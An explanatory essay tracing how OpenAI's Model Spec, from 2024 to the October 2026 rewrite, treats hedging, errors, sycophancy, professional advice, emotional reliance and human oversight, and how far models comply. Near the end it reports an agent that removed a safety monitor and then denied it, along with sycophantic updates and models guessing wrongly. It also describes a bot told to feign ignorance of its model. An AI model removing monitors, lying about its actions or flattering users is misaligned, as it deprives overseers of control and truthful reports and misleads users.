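A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), counts eight versions of the Spec from May 2024 to October 2026. These are the points in each that matter most for trust:

| Version | What it contains or adds |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | The first version, which already ranks confident and hedged answers |
| February 2025 | A heading called "Seek the truth together", under which models should help users make their own decisions |
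| April 2025 | A rule against sycophancy, in force when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update |
| September 2025 | Rules for agents, which should stay within an agreed scope and disclose irreversible actions |
| October 2025 | A rule on respecting the user's real-world ties, and guidance on delusions and mania |
| December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 2026 | A section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", and guidance on questions with false premises |
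| October 2026 | A new structure built on five values, with new defaults on human agency |

OpenAI kept the main headings of the October 2025 text until the 2026 rewrite, adding only one for users under 18, so that text is a good guide to the rules for most of the period.

In the October 2025 Model Spec's passages on uncertainty, errors, sycophancy, professional advice and real-world ties, OpenAI (2025) discusses overreliance without using the word. It writes about the harm to users from "relying on a wrong answer", and says they should not rely solely on the model for legal, medical or financial questions. It mostly uses "trust" to mean something a model earns through honesty and loses through flattery. In its release note for the same version, OpenAI says the new rule on real-world ties discourages behaviour that could contribute to "emotional reliance on the assistant".

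### When should a model hedge?

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, influence what the user does. The decision should depend on how uncertain the answer is and how much harm a wrong one could do. For example, a small doubt is worth mentioning when the question is about a dose of medicine, but probably not when it's about the year a film came out.

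The model may be unsure because it doesn't know enough, its information is out of date, the request is ambiguous, or the question has no definite answer or is about the future. OpenAI wants it to express uncertainty in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to give percentages only when somebody asks for them. For doubtful numbers, it should use round figures or ranges. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, "over 100" is a better answer than 127, which looks more exact than the evidence allows.

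OpenAI also ranks five possible outcomes and illustrates all of them with examples about MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text, and nobody can guess one. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which is in many programming tutorials, but OpenAI assumes it has not memorised the hash of "gremlin".

| Outcome, from best to worst | The model's answer | OpenAI's verdict |
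|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | It gives the hash of "hello" | Compliant |
| Hedged right answer | It gives the same hash after "If I remember correctly" | Minor issues |
| No answer | It isn't sure about "gremlin" and recommends a tool that computes hashes | Compliant |
| Hedged wrong answer | It gives a wrong hash for "gremlin" after "I believe it's" | Violation |
| Confident wrong answer | It gives a wrong hash for "gremlin" with no hedge | Violation, and worse than with the hedge |

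The hedge about "hello" is a fault because it gives the user a reason to check an answer that doesn't need checking. OpenAI judges the "I'm not sure" about "gremlin" more favorably, even though it ranks declining to answer below a hedged right answer as an outcome. Its verdicts depend on what the model could have known, and without a tool, the model could do no better on "gremlin" than honestly say it wasn't sure.

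A model can't apply the ranking directly, because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. It has to go by its confidence. Suppose, with made-up scores, that a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2:

- At 90% confidence, a plain answer is worth 0.9 − (0.1 × 2) = 0.7 points on average and a hedged one 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, so the model should answer plainly.
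- At 70%, a plain answer is worth 0.1 points and a hedged one 0.26, so it should hedge.
- At 50%, both scores are negative, so it should decline.

With these scores, the model should decline below about 56% confidence and answer without hedging above about 83%. If errors did four times as much damage, the thresholds would rise to about 83% and 95%. So a model that is 80% sure should give a hedged answer to a casual question and decline a dangerous one. OpenAI gives only the order of the outcomes, though, so two developers could follow it faithfully and still train models that hedge at very different confidence levels.

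OpenAI doesn't apply the ranking mechanically either. In one of its examples, a competition problem, the model has to find the smallest sphere that can hold any rectangular box with a volume of 23 and a surface area of 54, and give the square of the sphere's radius. The answer is 657/64, or about 10.3, because the box that needs the largest sphere measures 2 by 2 by 5.75.

The Model Spec finds minor issues in an unsuccessful attempt at a hard question that is acknowledged as such. It gives the same verdict to the wrong answer 337 if the response identifies which assumptions are doubtful, even though a hedged wrong answer ranks below no answer. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is giving up and saying the question is too hard.

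The answer of 337 is badly wrong. It implies a sphere more than 36 units across, for boxes whose longest diagonal is about 6.4. But the response identifies the doubtful assumption, so the user knows which step to check. They would have learned much less from a bare "I'm not sure." This may be why OpenAI is lenient here but strict about the hash, where a wrong string of characters has no reasoning to inspect.

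Hedging can also be a way to avoid answering. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and a reply that it's hard to say and all just speculation is a violation. The model should instead pass on what people have reported, add its own guesses and label them as such, and mention that neither company has confirmed the reason. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, refusing to answer and guessing that it's ibuprofen are both violations. The model should ask the user for the name on the label.

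### Errors, flattery and professional advice

Under the rule on errors, a model that isn't confident enough should look up the answer, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. It should leave out doubtful details that aren't essential. Omitting them makes answers more accurate but hides some of the doubt. Someone who reads a biography with no birth year can't tell whether the model left it out because its confidence was low or because the year wasn't important.

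OpenAI also asks the model to check its reasoning and to admit significant mistakes immediately. If the model names Sydney as Australia's capital and then corrects itself to Canberra, its response still has minor issues, because it should have given the right city first.

The rule against sycophancy requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. The model may sympathise with a user's opinion but should not adopt it just to agree. When somebody asks for comments on their work, OpenAI wants the model to act as a "firm sounding board". In one example, a user shares a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room. The model may praise its odd details but should also point out that it doesn't follow the usual syllable pattern. The model may not tell white lies either. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the model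 should not say that she surely will.

On legal, medical and financial questions, OpenAI wants the model to give information but not the definite advice that a licensed professional should give. The model should also add a short disclaimer or suggest professional help. For example, if a user asks why they get dizzy when they stand up, the model may explain that this is typically caused by a sudden drop in blood pressure, called orthostatic hypotension, list common reasons for the drop, and say when to see a doctor. It may not simply tell the user that they have the condition.

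Refusing to help is also a violation, as when a user asks whether to buy a certain stock and the model says only that it isn't a licensed financial adviser. The model should offer to set out the case for and against buying it.

The Spec's rule covers what the model says to anyone, including a person asking about their own dizziness. The usage policies have a separate rule about what OpenAI's customers may build or offer.

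### What if a user asks for no caveats?

OpenAI gives each rule in the Spec a level of authority, which determines who can change it. In October 2025 the rules on trust had these levels:

| Rule | Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect real-world ties | Root | Nobody |
| Give information without regulated advice | Developer | Developers |
| Do not lie; don't be sycophantic; avoid errors | User | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
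| Express uncertainty; point out conflicts with the user's long-term goals | Guideline | Developers and users, even by implication |

OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at the guideline level to keep the model from becoming paternalistic. The rule about expressing uncertainty is a guideline, so it is among the easiest to override. A user who asks for a story told by a boastful sea captain has probably overridden it without mentioning hedges.

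Suppose instead that a user tells ChatGPT to stop adding caveats. The model should drop its routine hedges but not start inventing facts, because wanting fewer caveats isn't an explicit request for errors. The case is harder when the model has a doubt that would materially change the user's understanding. OpenAI regards deliberately withholding such information as a lie, and the user has not asked to be misled. The most sensible reading is that the model should still mention the doubt, once and briefly. On a medical question it should also keep the short disclaimer, because a user can't override a developer-level rule.

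Developers have more freedom, and their users may not know how they have used it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company builds a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say it doesn't know which model it runs on. When a user asks, the bot says it isn't sure and is "just a bot named Fred", which reads like honest uncertainty but hides information the model has. OpenAI counts this as compliant, although it adds that using a model to mislead others may break the usage policies.

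OpenAI promises that customisation of its own products, including ChatGPT, will never override a rule above the guideline level. The promise covers the rules against lying and flattery, but not the uncertainty rule, which is a guideline.

### Ties to other people, and users under 18

The rule on real-world ties is much harder to remove. OpenAI added it in October 2025, the same month it first tested for emotional reliance. The model must not take part in any relationship that undermines the user's ability or wish to have meaningful relationships with people. It also must not flirt unprompted or otherwise escalate emotional closeness.

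OpenAI's examples allow the model to be warm. If a user confesses romantic feelings for the model, it can say that feeling close is natural, and is all right as long as the user doesn't withdraw from real life, but it should not claim a special connection in return. If a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model can sympathise but should suggest that the user share their feelings with those friends.

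The rule also covers decisions. If a user who is unsure about her boyfriend asks whether she should break up with him, a model that answers yes breaks the rule, even if yes is good advice, because the choice should be hers. This is about as close as the October 2025 rules come to addressing the broader worry that people will let a model think for them. It is a little odd that nobody can override this rule, since a friend would often just answer the question.

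In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for teenagers to the Model Spec, building on the rules for everyone. As OpenAI summarises them, the model should refuse to take part in sexual or violent immersive roleplay or to help a teenager hide harm. If there is a credible risk, it should step in early and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It should also make clear that AI can offer guidance but can't replace real-world care. This last principle directly addresses how far to trust the model, and OpenAI wrote it for the users it thought most needed it. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle relationships with teenagers.

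### The October 2026 rewrite

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained that models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It also began to call the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

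Honesty was part of "Seek the truth together" and now has its own main heading. According to Newsroom America, it means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Neither OpenAI's release note nor 日本時事新聞's comparison of the August and October texts lists the uncertainty rule among the changes. This suggests that the rule remains in some form, though its ranking of answers may have changed.

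The value of human agency is more of a departure. OpenAI wants the model to strengthen people's ability to understand their situation, make decisions and act for themselves. 日本時事新聞 reports a new rule for requests that conflict with a user's stated wish to learn a skill. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, without an unwanted lecture, then let the user choose whether it does the work for them or with them.

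When a user who has told ChatGPT that she is learning Spanish asks it to translate a letter to her landlord, the model might offer to go through her own draft with her. If she needs the letter in ten minutes, she can say so and get the translation.

This rule addresses the loss of skills more directly than anything else in the Spec. Its weakness is that it applies only when the user has mentioned the goal. Many of the Turkish students who learned less with an ordinary chatbot probably wanted to finish their exercises and would not have said they wanted to learn algebra. The October 2025 text was broader in one respect, because OpenAI told the model to assume that users' long-term goals include learning. Under that guideline, the model would point out a possible conflict with those goals and then respect the user's decision. The new rule adds a specific offer to do the work together.

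The section on agency also covers ties to other people. The model should encourage the user's contact with people around them, as far as this fits the user's goals, and should not become a substitute for relationships. The condition about the user's goals could make the rule less paternalistic, but it could also weaken it, because someone who says they want to be left alone with their chatbot may be the kind of person the 2025 rule was meant to help.

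The principles for teenagers lost their separate heading and moved into the section on minimising harm. All the rules in that section apply to teenagers, along with extra ones such as involving a trusted adult when safety is at stake.

Some of the new guidance concerns what users believe about the model's memory. The model should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred, and make no unsupported claims about what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. The older rules left this gap, which matters because users can't easily check what ChatGPT remembers, as they could a fact about Paraguay.

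OpenAI also strengthened the rules on oversight. At root level, the model must cooperate with authorised people who want to monitor, correct or stop it, and must accept that its judgement can be wrong even when it is confident. This rule concerns people with authority over the model and doesn't ensure that an ordinary user looks at what an agent is doing.

The rule on side effects is the relevant one for ordinary users, and OpenAI moved it from root level to user level. An agent now needs explicit and specific permission before it burdens the user with significant side effects that the request didn't imply. A user can waive this protection by instruction. The earlier text already had good advice on how to ask. The agent should state what information it will send, to whom, and whether anything about the request looks unusual. OpenAI also warned there that trivial questions waste people's time,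 and the experiments on approval fatigue support this.

### Style that follows the user

OpenAI retired most of its style rules, including those on warmth, Markdown formatting and keeping spoken answers short. It now deliberately leaves many details of tone and personality to users' preferences.

This gives people more control, but it could also work against the honesty rules. If a model learns that a user likes short, decisive replies, it may treat a hedge as a matter of tone and drop it, even when the hedge is part of the content. OpenAI's default of approaching questions objectively is a partial safeguard. Newsroom America notes that users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. The same principle would have to apply to how confident the model sounds.

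Mowshowitz objects to the deletions for another reason. The material OpenAI removed as style included the entire "love humanity" and "be curious" sections and mentions of kindness. He argues that these are not style and that OpenAI should have given them more authority instead. Overall, he finds the new Spec close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and considers both solid.

His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. He may have in mind examples like one that 日本時事新聞 describes, in which a user who once asked ChatGPT not to let him order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than refuse or order the cake without comment. Few people would disagree, but the example doesn't show what the model should do when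 a user makes an exception every night.

Mowshowitz also regrets a change to the Spec's list of risks. The older list separated a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that understands the task and makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug. The new list combines them as failures that originate with the model. The distinction helps anyone deciding how to check an answer, because looking up the dose will catch a mistake but may not reveal that an agent has been pursuing the wrong goal.

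OpenAI does not appear to have answered him, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck.

### Do the models follow these rules?

OpenAI wrote in October 2025, and again a year later, that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. The second time, it added that it was exploring new training methods and would share results in future updates. It had begun to measure how well models follow the Spec by February 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. There appears to be no separate public score for the uncertainty rule, so the evidence on how well models follow it is indirect.

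In March 2026, OpenAI announced that a new version of GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". The previous version had evidently hedged too much in some places and too little in others, the two faults described in the Model Spec's uncertainty rule.

OpenAI was still correcting flattery in some of its models a year and a half after the sycophantic GPT-4o. On the day of the October 2026 rewrite, it released an update to make GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* shows that the update applied to free users, users on the cheap Go plan and people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro users got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit.

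Independent tests suggest that the uncertainty rule has had a limited effect on guessing. In Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than it declined when it didn't have the right answer. OpenAI ranks declining above any wrong answer, hedged or not. In many of these cases, the model may have overestimated its chance of being right rather than disobeyed the rule, but the user gets a wrong answer either way.

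The evidence is better for the rule on real-world ties, because OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance cover much of the same behaviour. GPT-5 did well on difficult text conversations in October 2025, while the voice models of July 2026 gave more unacceptable replies to real speech. Models can evidently break this rule even though nobody can override it.

Agents have also broken the rules on honesty. Constantin recalls that, a week before the rewrite, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why users should not trust a model's account of its own actions just because the Spec requires it to be truthful.

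### Is calibrated trust OpenAI's own idea?

The idea of calibrated trust is mostly a reader's summary of these rules. OpenAI comes closest to it in a rule of thumb that tells the model to hedge when a hedge would or should influence the user's behaviour. The word "should" implies that some answers need checking even if the user isn't inclined to check them. OpenAI also asks the model to consider what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer, so reliance was clearly part of OpenAI's reasoning.

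But a model can follow every rule in the Spec and still have users who trust it too much or too little. Even if it hedges only on its doubtful answers, one user may skim past the hedges and accept every error, while another who distrusts AI may reject even correct answers given without hedges.

To address belief directly, OpenAI would need a rule that depends on what the user does. For example, the model might point out that a user has put ten of its answers into a legal filing without opening a source. The October 2025 guideline on long-term goals could support this, because it let the model mention its own limitations when they might hinder the user. However, OpenAI wanted the model to raise such a concern briefly and then respect the user's decision. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, the model should state the scientific consensus without pressing the point.

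OpenAI leaves users to decide what to believe because it regards forming opinions as part of a person's autonomy and doesn't want its models to steer people, even towards the truth. A model that kept testing whether its users believed it too readily would also be tiresome. For most questions, this is the right choice. It is harder to defend for a drug dose, where OpenAI asks the model to give a more explicit warning but not to check that the user has understood it.
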